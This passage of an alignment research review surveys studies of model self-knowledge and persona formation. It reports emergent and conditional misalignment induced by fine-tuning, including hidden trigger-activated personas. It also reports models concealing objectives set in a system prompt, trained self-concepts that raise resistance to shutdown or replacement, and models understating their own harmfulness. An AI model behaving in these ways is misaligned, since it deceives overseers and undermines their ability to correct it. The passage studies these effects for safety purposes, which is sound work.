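*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) also tests the effect of reversing the training. It builds on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in general. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. None of the data contained self-assessments.

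The models' average rating of their own harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.04 to 0.53 and then fell to 0.19. Across 15 versions of the models, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness. The effect was clearer for trivia than for code.

However, the two smaller models often remained more harmful than they had been at the start, even after their self-ratings of harmfulness had dropped. An operator who relied on those ratings would have stopped the repair too early. The study also can't rule out that calling itself harmful is just part of the harmful character the model learned to play.

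### Would the answer fit any AI?

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports the most thorough negative result. Its nine tests measured how often models did things such as show bias, lie under pressure or cheat on tasks, across many situations. One test measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. The models then predicted these rates. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so a model did well if it predicted higher rates for the situations in which it misbehaved more often. A model that gave the same figure for every situation scored zero.

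The researchers tested six smaller models and three frontier models, the frontier models both with and without reasoning. They varied how much information a model received, and at each level they added a comparison in which the question was not about the model itself.

| Information given | The model, about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, the model on AI agents in general |
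| Its own measured rates in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28, Claude Sonnet 4 reading the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, the model on AI agents in general |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.35, the average of other models' answers about themselves |
| Nothing from the model | – | 0.53, the average of other models' real behaviour |

A model could score 0.24 without self-knowledge, by judging that any assistant would struggle with certain questions. If it knew something about itself in particular, its score should drop when the question is about AI agents in general, but the right-hand column shows no drop.

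Claude Sonnet 4 might have won the second comparison only because it is better at reading records. To test this, the researchers had each smaller model read the records of all the smaller models, including its own. The average correlation was 0.24 for a model's own record and 0.25 for the others'. They also checked whether each model's answers fitted its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. When the models could see the exact questions, their answers correlated with their own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25.

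A weak correlation between models' self-reports and their behaviour means little when hardly any of the variation in that behaviour is specific to a model. On a test of general knowledge, only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation was model-specific, because the same subjects were hard for all the models. On tests of whether agents follow company policy, as much as 97 per cent was model-specific, yet self-reports still had correlations of only 0.01 and 0.08 with behaviour.

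Asking a model about itself changed the answer, mostly in the model's favour. For harmful behaviour, models put their own rates 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Models seem to answer "Would you" questions by stating a policy instead of giving an estimate. In one comparison, 72 per cent of models' answers about themselves were exactly zero, against 49 per cent of their answers about a typical AI.

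Post-training can make models less willing to report on themselves. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspection tests, and that versions trained to refuse less did better. But reluctance doesn't explain the weak self-reports in Blandfort and Pawar's study. They also asked models only how many items on a list applied to them, so that a model could admit to a behaviour without identifying it, and found no hidden knowledge.

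Models showed a little self-knowledge. When they could see the exact questions, their predictions about themselves correlated weakly (0.12) with their behaviour, after adjusting for what other models did. Some of that correlation may come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge.

These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Betley and colleagues compared versions of a model that training had pushed to opposite extremes, and the misalignment study compared stages of training that were just as far apart. Blandfort and Pawar examined where a tendency is stronger or weaker within one model's behaviour. A model might correctly report that it has become bold but be unable to report whether it takes more risks with money or with its reputation. The misalignment study also lacked the generic control, so a model that rated itself as harmful might have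 given every AI the same rating, just as the bold model described Lucy as bold.

### Training a model on its own record

If models lack this knowledge, developers could try to teach it. Blandfort and Pawar showed groups of example questions to four models and asked each model how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes". They trained the models to give the measured number. This is an unusual kind of off-policy text because a number such as "83" is true of the model even though the model would not have said it.

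They tested the result on a trait that varies a lot between models, the tendency to say "yes" whatever the question. For 40 kinds of question that were not in the training data, they compared each model's predictions with its behaviour after training and with the older behaviour that had supplied the targets.

| Model | Match with own behaviour, before training | Match with new behaviour, after training | Match with old behaviour, after training | Average change in the trait |
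|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models got better at predicting their own behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour. According to the paper, Llama, which changed most, partly describes its behaviour before training. The figures show this more clearly for Qwen, whose predictions fitted its old behaviour better than its new one. Researchers therefore have to measure behaviour again after any such training, or they may mistake accurate recall of the training targets for knowledge of current behaviour.

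On a test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41 after training. But training had also made Gemma more typical, which improved predictions based only on other models' behaviour by 0.12, so only the remaining 0.29 could count as better self-knowledge.

The gains were narrow. Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder and colleagues' training, which raised Llama's accuracy at predicting single answers from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but its self-reports about rates of behaviour barely improved, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that a model's next answer is already present in its internal activity when it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect that answer to the report. A rate across many situations would not be present there, so the model could only memorise it. They did not examine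 the models' internal activity to test this.

### Claiming another company's name

The simplest statement a model can make about itself is who made it, and models often get it wrong. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of 41 commercial models named the wrong developer. Models that claim another company as their maker mostly name Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, according to *STEMMA* (2026), a study of how consistently models identify themselves. Models that reason before answering may do better. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four such models named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials.

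A model can give the wrong name for itself for several reasons, though people often take the mistake as proof of distillation. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers may learn to say "I am ChatGPT" if its developers don't filter out such sentences, as K2-V2's developers had to do. A model can also learn the wrong name in pretraining, because web pages contain many copied conversations with well-known assistants. GPT-4 has called itself GPT-3, which can happen without training on another developer's model, since text written before a model's release can only be about its predecessors. A leading question can also be enough to cause the mistake. Google's Bard said yes when a user asked it in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it.

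In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used such mistakes to measure distillation. They used prompts designed to break through the models' trained identity. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B falsely claimed to be another known model in 20.8 per cent of attempts, and its chat version in 0.1 per cent. Lee and colleagues conclude that base models are more distilled, but the chat version started from the base version's weights, so it had learned from all the same text. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning taught it the right name.

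The opposite inference is also weak. Li, Zhuang and colleagues found that the outputs of models confused about their identity were clearly different, and concluded that the confusion came from hallucination, not copying. This is good evidence that the models aren't relabeled copies of one another, but it doesn't exclude a model that trained on some of another model's answers and kept its own way of writing.

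### Self-descriptions installed by fine-tuning

Some self-descriptions, unlike a model's name, can't be checked against a settled fact, such as whether "I" means the model's weights or the conversation it is having. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested what happens when training supplies an answer. They wrote five definitions of "I" and trained five open models on each. Every training set had 1,200 short exchanges. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, so the text was off-model, but the trained models wrote their own reasoning for the examples, to protect their ability to reason. A second model checked that no answer expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

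The researchers then asked the model whether to approve a plan that would end one thing, for example by deleting every copy of the weights. They also asked whether an identical copy running elsewhere was the model itself, and whether such a copy could replace it.

| What "I" means after training | Rise in rejecting plans to end it (points) | Calls an identical copy itself (%) | Accepts replacement by an identical copy (%) | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model (%) |
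|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | under 1 | 47 | 58 |
| The weights | 45 | 70 | 74 | 18 |
| The running process | 52 | 0 | 11 | 5 |
| The model family | 27 | 39 | 74 | 28 |
| The goal | 8 | 80 | 95 | 52 |
| The preferences | 24 | 83 | 84 | 13 |

The models mostly became more willing to give up things outside their new definition of themselves, and did not become more resistant to change in general. Models whose definition allows for copies approved of making a copy of themselves in 42 to 53 per cent of cases, up from 15 per cent before training.

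So a model's self-description and its choices can agree even though it has never observed itself. Here training changed the description and the choices followed, whereas in the earlier studies it changed the behaviour and the description followed. An evaluator who tested one of these models later would find its account of itself consistent, even though that account came from sentences Claude wrote.

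The evidence is limited because Hao and Ho trained each version only once and had the models choose between options in written scenarios, with no real copies or shutdowns. These choices are statements about what a model would do, and Blandfort and Pawar give good reason not to treat such statements as behaviour.

### The missing comparison

No study found so far directly compares a model's self-knowledge after on-policy and off-policy training. Two come near it.

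In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. For SFT, the model wrote 900 recipes and a program replaced the banned ingredients, which made the recipes off-policy. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote new recipes and received more reward for those with fewer banned ingredients.

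| | Before training | SFT on edited recipes | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes without any banned ingredient (%) | 4.0 | 89.7 | 91.7 |
| Banned ingredients it says it avoids, of 5 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Dishes where it says a chef would use one (%) | 93.0 | 35.7 | 13.7 |

Both methods taught the model to follow the rule but not to state it. Adding 20 SFT examples in which the model listed its banned ingredients didn't help. The model trained on-policy was slightly worse at stating the rule, but this comparison isn't a fair test of the effect of authorship. The reward penalized every mention of garlic, and a model can't report that it avoids garlic without writing the word. The last row suggests that the model had partly stopped naming these ingredients in any context.

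Agarwal also reports that a model's stated choice of ingredients predicted its recipes with 87.8 per cent accuracy. But the model in that test left out garlic only 19 per cent of the time, so it is very unlikely to have been one of the two models that had learned the rule.

The other study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), used Lindsey's test of whether a model notices a concept that researchers have added to its internal activity. It further trained the SFT version of OLMo-3.1-32B on 5,000 pairs of better and worse answers. After DPO, the model reported an added concept 14.4 points more often when there was one than when there wasn't. After SFT on the better answers alone, it did so 13.5 points less often. Both methods used the same fixed text, so the contrast between better and worse answers caused the difference, and the experiment can't show whether it matters who wrote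 the text.

A direct test could start with one model and one tendency that it already shows occasionally, such as giving in when a user disagrees. Researchers would train separate copies to give in more often, using different sources of text:

- the copy's own fresh answers, keeping those in which it gives in
- the original model's answers under an instruction to give in, with the instruction removed for training
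- another model's answers to the same prompts
- those same answers after the original model has reworded them

The text should contain no statements about the speaker, because the copies could repeat them. Training would stop when all the copies give in equally often, because a larger change may be easier to notice or harder to track. The copies would then predict how often they give in across many new subjects, and the researchers would compare each copy's predictions with its new behaviour and with the original model's behaviour.

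The controls would come from the studies above. Each copy would also answer questions about AI agents in general, and an outside model would make predictions after training on the same data. If the third copy's predictions stayed closer to the original model's behaviour than the first copy's did, and rewording removed the difference, then another author's wording would be causing self-knowledge to lag. If all four copies did equally well but no better than the outside model, the source of the text would not matter, and none would have shown special knowledge of itself.

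## Does the model end up behaving as one character or several?

Hao and Ho changed how models describe themselves by training them on statements about "I". Text without such statements can also change a model's character, because the model may come to resemble whoever seems to be speaking in the turns it is trained on.

### What sort of speaker would write this?

In pretraining, a language model learns to continue text by many kinds of people and fictional characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that the assistant is one more such character, which later training refines. On this view, training on a reply makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that prompt. In terms of Bayes' rule,

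$$P(c\mid x,y)\propto P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c)$$

where c is a character, x the prompt and y the reply.

Suppose the model starts by assigning a probability of 99 per cent to an honest programmer and 1 per cent to a saboteur. When nobody has asked for insecure code, the honest programmer writes it 1 per cent of the time and the saboteur 50 per cent. One insecure reply raises the saboteur's probability to 34 per cent, and a second raises it to 96 per cent. A saboteur might also give harmful medical advice, so the model's answers could change on subjects that were never in the training data.

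In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. Claude had written the code, so GPT-4o was training on text from another model. The fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). This is the best-known case of emergent misalignment.

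Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training and found a feature they call the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Marks and colleagues point out that this feature also responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in open models to web pages about villains.

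Emergent misalignment can occur even when a model trains on its own answers. Wang and colleagues also caused it with reinforcement learning, in which o3-mini wrote the answers and a grader rewarded the bad ones. Some of the model's reasoning then mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

Assistants can also pick up traits from text that contains no direct evidence about them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found this effect with third-person stories about human characters.

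### Misalignment that standard questions miss

Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues suspected that such repairs might only hide the misalignment. In the usual test, the model answers eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and another model rates its answers. Dubiński's team asked the same questions in forms that resembled the training data.

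In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the user in the prompt was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The researchers call this conditional misalignment.

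The effect was larger when the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary chat answers. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. When the system prompt included an instruction to answer in a Python template, the rate was 25.0 per cent. With the same instruction, it was 22.3 per cent when only a fifth of the data was insecure code.

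Training on harmless answers after the insecure code reduced misalignment much more than mixing the two. After 10,000 such answers, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was about 0.1 per cent on the standard questions and still only 0.41 per cent with the coding prompt. The remaining misalignment is weak support for the idea that later training merely hides the problem.

### Giving the model a reason

In the saboteur example, if the user asks for insecure code, writing it is no longer evidence against the honest programmer. Both characters would write it, so the saboteur's probability stays at 1 per cent. Developers apply this idea in inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, and remove it when the model is in use.

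Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary training, the model learned both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", it afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals. Similarly, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, though the models still wrote insecure code.

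Tan and colleagues' explanation for this is that a prompt that makes the model expect Spanish also makes the Spanish words less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. The content of the prompt matters, since a similar prompt that didn't mention the flaws in the code gave no protection. A prompt that relied on an invented fact worked only after the model had learned that fact. A separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the instructions that most strongly produce the behaviour before training tend to work best as inoculation prompts. These results fit both explanations, because a prompt that makes a reply less surprising usually also makes it weaker evidence of bad character.

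However, an inoculation prompt can still trigger the behaviour after training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with about 3,000 ordinary answers. All 90 questions included a request for the same unusual answer format. When the researchers asked for the model's name in that format, 31 per cent of the answers were Hitler. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training reduced this to nearly zero in nine of ten runs. But when they used that sentence again in testing, nearly every answer was Hitler.

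Other prompts also triggered the Hitler persona, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training prompt. If the model had learned to treat the training prompt as a reason for the odd answers, this one should not have triggered the persona. The words the two prompts share seem to have affected the model more than their meaning did.

### False answers from two authors

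Developers often use inoculation prompts in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own text. To test whether it matters who wrote the training text, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B answer the same trivia questions under a prompt that asked for obviously wrong answers to trivia and truthful replies to everything else. For example, GPT-4.1 answered that Mars is the eleventh planet from the Sun, and Qwen answered that it is the 47th. They then trained GPT-4.1 on either its own answers or Qwen's, with 6,000 questions in each set and the same prompt.

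Training a model on unselected samples of its own text would barely change it, so the researchers discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a". They also removed correct answers, refusals and hints that the answer was deliberately wrong.

When tested with the same prompt used in training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 11.6 per cent of the time after training on its own false answers and 21.6 per cent after training on Qwen's. The prompt asks for truthful replies to such questions, so the model was not simply following instructions. After training on its own false answers, it gave no misaligned answers under two similar prompts, one of which asked for correct answers to trivia.

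The researchers trained only one copy of GPT-4.1 on each set, and the sets differed in the kind of lie as well as the wording. They also repeated the experiment with other models and other rules for discarding answers.

| Model trained | Answers kept | Misaligned after training on its own answers (%) | Misaligned after training on the other model's answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No word beginning with "a" | 11.6 | 21.6 |
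| Qwen3-32B | No word beginning with "a" | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | No "was", at least 12 words | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No word beginning with "s", at most 8 words | 2.1 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | No word beginning with "s", at most 8 words | 15.1 | 16.1 |

Qwen seems to gain little from training on its own answers, except in the third row. Dubiński and colleagues explain the exception by saying that GPT-4.1's answers are further from Qwen's usual output under the rule about "was". But between the second and third rows, the rate after training on GPT-4.1's answers hardly changed, while the rate after training on Qwen's own answers fell from 12.0 to 2.3 per cent. In a sample, the rule about "a" kept 22 per cent of Qwen's answers and the rule about "was" kept 45 per cent. Such heavy selection may have left answers that Qwen wrote but that were no longer typical of it.

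A more gradual comparison supports this. The researchers collected answers from five models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama-3.1-8B), all of them false, to 5,062 questions. For each question, they ranked the five answers by their NLL under the model they were about to train, then grouped the answers by rank into five training sets, from least to most surprising.

When the training prompt was repeated, DeepSeek's misalignment rose from 0.2 per cent after the first, least surprising set to 8.7 per cent after the fourth, then fell to 7.4 per cent after the fifth. Qwen's rose from 2.7 per cent after the first set to 15.8 per cent after the fourth. The increase is not perfectly steady, but Qwen clearly does better with text close to its usual output. In the last row of the table, the same training prompt with Qwen's own answers gave 15.1 per cent.

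The series can't show that surprise itself causes the misalignment. The least surprising set came mostly from the model being trained, while the most surprising set came from smaller or less similar models, which may also have told different kinds of lies.

The benefit of unsurprising text also depended on the inoculation prompt. Without it, DeepSeek's misalignment was between 17.9 and 24.9 per cent across the five sets, and slightly lower for the more surprising sets. GPT-4.1's results depended on the training prompts in a similar way. When those prompts asked for insecure code for teaching and the test used a classroom prompt, 8.0 per cent of its answers were misaligned after training on Claude's code and none after training on its own. When the researchers removed the stated reason from the training prompts, misalignment appeared even on standard questions, in 57.7 per cent of answers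 after training on Claude's code and 28.7 per cent after training on GPT-4.1's. When the training data was bad security advice with no stated reason, GPT-4.1's own text led to more misalignment than Qwen's, at 76.8 per cent against 56.3.

Removing the stated reason made GPT-4.1's own text off-policy, like the pirate answers, because the model would have been unlikely to write it without the request.

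Reasoning in the assistant turn might supply a similar explanation, for example that the user wants a wrong answer. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek on false answers that Qwen had written after reasoning. With the training prompt repeated, 3.1 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were misaligned if the training text included Qwen's reasoning, and 6.3 per cent if they had removed it. They also compare these figures with the 18.4 per cent in the table, but the training answers behind that figure had at most 8 words and these had at least 20, so length could explain part of the larger difference. When Qwen was trained on answers that included DeepSeek's reasoning, its rate was 17.0 per cent, about the same as without any reasoning.

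### Predicting a change of character

NLL doesn't show what kind of character a text suggests. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed projection difference, a measure for particular traits.

A persona vector is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) find one by having the model answer questions, with instructions to show the trait in some answers and avoid it in others. A second model removes answers that don't follow the instruction or make no sense. The vector is the average activity during the remaining answers with the trait, minus the average during those without it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted such vectors after only 0.22 per cent of OLMo-3's pretraining, and these early vectors still changed the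 behaviour of the finished chat model. This supports the idea that later training draws on characters the model already represents.

Projection difference compares each training response $y_i$ with the model's own response $\hat y_i$ to the same prompt $x_i$:

$$\Delta P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,\hat y_i)\bigr)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

h is the model's average internal activity over a response, v is the persona vector and N is the number of examples. A large positive value predicts that training will strengthen the trait. Subtracting the model's own response matters because some prompts call for the trait. Almost anyone asked for a joke will write something humorous, so humour in the training answer predicts a change only if it exceeds the humour in the model's own answer.

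For unselected on-policy text, the difference is zero on average. Text by another author can also score near zero on a trait, even if its wording is odd. But someone has to choose the trait in advance, and an average can hide a small harmful part of a dataset. If 5 per cent of the examples are insecure code and the rest are the model's own answers, the average is a twentieth of the value for the insecure code alone. Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment even with such a mixture. Developers would therefore also need to check the scores of individual examples.

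Reading the training data is not a reliable way to predict how a model will behave. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that cause unexpected behaviour. On a sample of 64, machine-learning researchers identified a behaviour the data would cause in 63 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A frontier model did so in 86 per cent. Unexpected effects also occur in commercial training, where a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

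The theory that a model infers a speaker from the text has a problem if people can rarely tell which speaker a text suggests until they see the result, because the theory can then explain almost any result afterwards. Tan and colleagues, for instance, caused emergent misalignment by training models on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which few readers would take as a sign of malice.

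### A character or a set of habits

The alternative is that fine-tuning teaches habits that spread to similar prompts without changing the model's character. Different behaviour in different settings is not enough to decide between the two explanations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by the traits and values that persist across situations, so a person who is formal at work and casual with friends still has one persona.

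Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that habits spread. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's representation of each test prompt was from the average training prompt. After training on insecure code or harmful advice, models gave less harmful answers to more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because they averaged answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best result.

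They also found that rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut misalignment by about half on average. The internal direction linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code was almost unrelated to the one in a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. This would be surprising if both models shared a single evil character.

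The comparison with prompted characters is less convincing. When a system prompt told models to be evil, the correlation with distance averaged only −0.08, but this average combines +0.69 for Gemma with −0.66 for OLMo, and OLMo's result was almost the same after fine-tuning. A system prompt is also present in every conversation, whereas a character learned from examples may appear only when certain prompts trigger it.

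Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far a trait spreads. They trained five models on one subject with many different settings and compared how often each model showed the trait there and on other subjects. The results roughly followed

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

where each p is the share of answers with the trait and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts it to a position on a normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 16 per cent about −1. If the trait belonged equally to every subject, α would be 0 and β would be 1. If it stayed with the training subject, β would be 0.

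Sycophancy came close to the first case. Models trained to flatter on legal questions flattered about as much on finance or sport. Unsafe advice spread less, and how much it spread depended on which layers the researchers trained. The slope from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. A model can therefore learn the same habit on the training subject while changing more or less on other subjects. The researchers did not find that the choice of layers mattered in this way for sycophancy, so whether a model behaves as one character or several may depend on the trait.

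The misaligned answers were also spread unevenly across the questions. After training on Claude's insecure code with a teaching request, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the classroom prompt mainly to three of the eight questions, those about gender roles, ruling the world and a single wish. After training on bad security advice, the model gave misaligned answers to questions including how to make money quickly and what to do when bored. A consistently malicious character should have given bad answers to all of these questions.

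The habits also spread to subjects absent from the training data. Training on poisoned recipes changed what models told a bored person on a fishing trip, and training on insecure code changed their answers about gender roles. Dubiński and colleagues therefore propose that training changes a model's general tendencies and also creates "conditional personas" that appear in particular contexts, much as some students lost their mathematical skill only in the mode they had learned from a teacher. The data support the view that behaviour is broad within a context and different outside it. They can't yet show whether each context brings out a character with stable values, because the tests count harmful answers without checking whether they are consistent with one another.

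## What does a model learn from edited or spliced conversations?

In the experiments with false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 learned to produce every falsehood in its training text. An edited conversation can also contain a mistake that the model reads but isn't trained to produce, because the loss mask can exclude individual assistant turns.

Suppose an engineer writes a conversation in which a user asks for the capital of Australia and the first assistant turn answers "Sydney". The user asks whether that was right, and the second assistant turn answers "No". In the first turn, the model would have given "Canberra" a probability of 0.98 and "Sydney" 0.01. In the second, given the conversation up to that point, it gives "No" a probability of 0.98.

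If both assistant turns count towards the loss, training pushes "Sydney" up by 0.99 and "Canberra" down by 0.98, while "No" gets a push of only 0.02, so the model mostly learns a false answer. If the mask removes the first turn, the model still reads "Sydney", but only the 0.02 push on "No" remains. The model then learns almost nothing, because it was already very likely to produce "No".

### Training a model to err and confess

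Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, used conversations like this one to make a model more honest about its aims. They call the method self-report fine-tuning (SRFT). They collected 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and used every question twice. In one copy the assistant answers correctly and in the other it answers falsely. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replies honestly. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on both assistant turns of these 770 conversations. (A related method, which OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes, has a model report how well its answer complied with the request.)

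The tests used four long tasks unrelated to school questions. In each, the system prompt gave the model a hidden objective and told it to keep the objective secret. In one task the model worked as a tutor and had to get the user's email address, and in another it booked flights and had to favour an expensive airline. Afterwards the researchers asked it to choose between two statements, one of which admitted to hidden goals. They scored the replies with F1, which is high only if the model admits to most of the hidden objectives and rarely admits to one that doesn't exist.

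The original GPT-4.1 always denied having hidden goals, so its F1 score was 0. After SRFT, the average F1 score was 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1 per cent of cases. When questioned further, the trained model revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. In three of the four tasks, the effect held even when the system prompt also supplied a harmless cover story. The trained model still completed its hidden objectives about as often as before.

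The model may instead have confessed more because it had become less obedient to system prompts, since both the objective and the order to conceal it came from the system prompt. Li and colleagues checked this with 247 prompts in which the user asks for something the system prompt forbids. They also trained versions with only one of the two assistant turns in the loss.

| Turns in the loss | Right answers to new questions (%) | Correct reports on an inserted answer (%) | Obeys the system prompt over the user (%) |
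|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 99 | 98 | 72 |
| Both | 61 | 96 | 61 |
| The admission only | 95 | 96 | 78 |
| The first answer only | 66 | 73 | 29 |

Obedience fell from 72 to 61 per cent after SRFT because of the false answers. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the confessions but doubt that it was the main cause. The fall does look too small to explain the rise in F1 from 0 to 0.98, but general obedience may not predict obedience to this one order well. Li and colleagues recommend tests in which the reason for secrecy doesn't come from an instruction.

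The false answers also made the model much less accurate on questions like those in the training data. But the researchers found no significant change in accuracy on three hard tests of science, mathematics and expert knowledge, provided they asked the model to reason step by step.

### Training only the admission

To compare versions of the training fairly, Li and colleagues questioned each model about the same transcripts, all written by the original GPT-4.1. The model trained on both turns revealed between 15 and 90 per cent of the hidden details. The model trained only on the admissions revealed none in any task, and in two of the four tasks it was also much less likely to admit that it had an objective.

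The table suggests why. GPT-4.1 could already report correctly on an inserted answer 98 per cent of the time, so it had very little to learn from the admissions, as in the Sydney example. Training on the first answers alone lowered that figure to 73 per cent. When the loss covers both turns, the model learns to give false answers while it learns to admit them, so there is some dishonesty for the admissions to correct. Li and colleagues offer this explanation, and a further test supports it. When they again left the false answers out of the loss but added a system prompt telling the model to answer falsely, some of the wider honesty came back.

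The admissions also had to match what the model believed. The test used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least seven times. In one training set, the assistant correctly called that answer false. In the other, it called the answer true, as the model believed. Training on the first set produced hardly any wider honesty, while training on the second restored much of it. Accuracy still matters when the model knows the answer, since reversing a random tenth of the admissions in the original data greatly weakened the effect.

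A system prompt could also limit what the model learned from the training, much as an inoculation prompt does. When every training conversation began with an instruction to admit factual mistakes, the model revealed no details in two of the four tasks. A prompt describing a person who values honesty above everything had the opposite effect in two tasks. Li and colleagues see no simple rule, because a prompt telling the model always to defend its answers should have strengthened the training most but made a difference in only one task.

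### Its own errors or someone else's

Training on errors the model already makes might avoid teaching it new ones. In a 2026 post on LessWrong, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested this, also with GPT-4.1. They asked it each question in MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, ten times and kept the questions it got right in 40 to 80 per cent of attempts. In one training set, the false first answer was one that GPT-4.1 had given itself, and in the other it was a wrong option that GPT-4.1 had never chosen. The questions, format and wording were otherwise identical. They made two versions of each set, one with 1,188 examples where the model saw the options and one with 976 where it answered freely.

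The two studies use opposite terms for the same kind of error. Li and colleagues call inserted errors "on-policy" once the model has learned to produce them, while Chaurasia and colleagues call such errors "off-policy" because the original model would not have made them.

In the first honesty test, the researchers put a right or wrong answer to a new question in the model's turn and asked the model whether it had been truthful. The score is the rate of confession after wrong answers minus the rate after right ones. Without pressure, every model did well, including the original. When told to defend the answer, the original model failed the test, but the two trained models did not. When told to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake, the model trained on inserted errors scored 48 points, while the model trained on its own errors scored 5, no better than the original.

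The gap widened on two of the tutor tasks from the earlier study. The model trained on inserted errors almost always admitted its hidden objective when asked directly, and it was the only version that reliably described the objective in reply to open questions. A third version, trained on all ten sampled answers to each question, again did much worse than the model trained on inserted errors.

The same training did far more damage to the model's knowledge. On questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, that the original GPT-4.1 answers correctly, the model got 48 per cent wrong after training on inserted errors, compared with 11 per cent after training on its own errors. The original SRFT model got 43 per cent wrong, so the damage wasn't specific to the new version.

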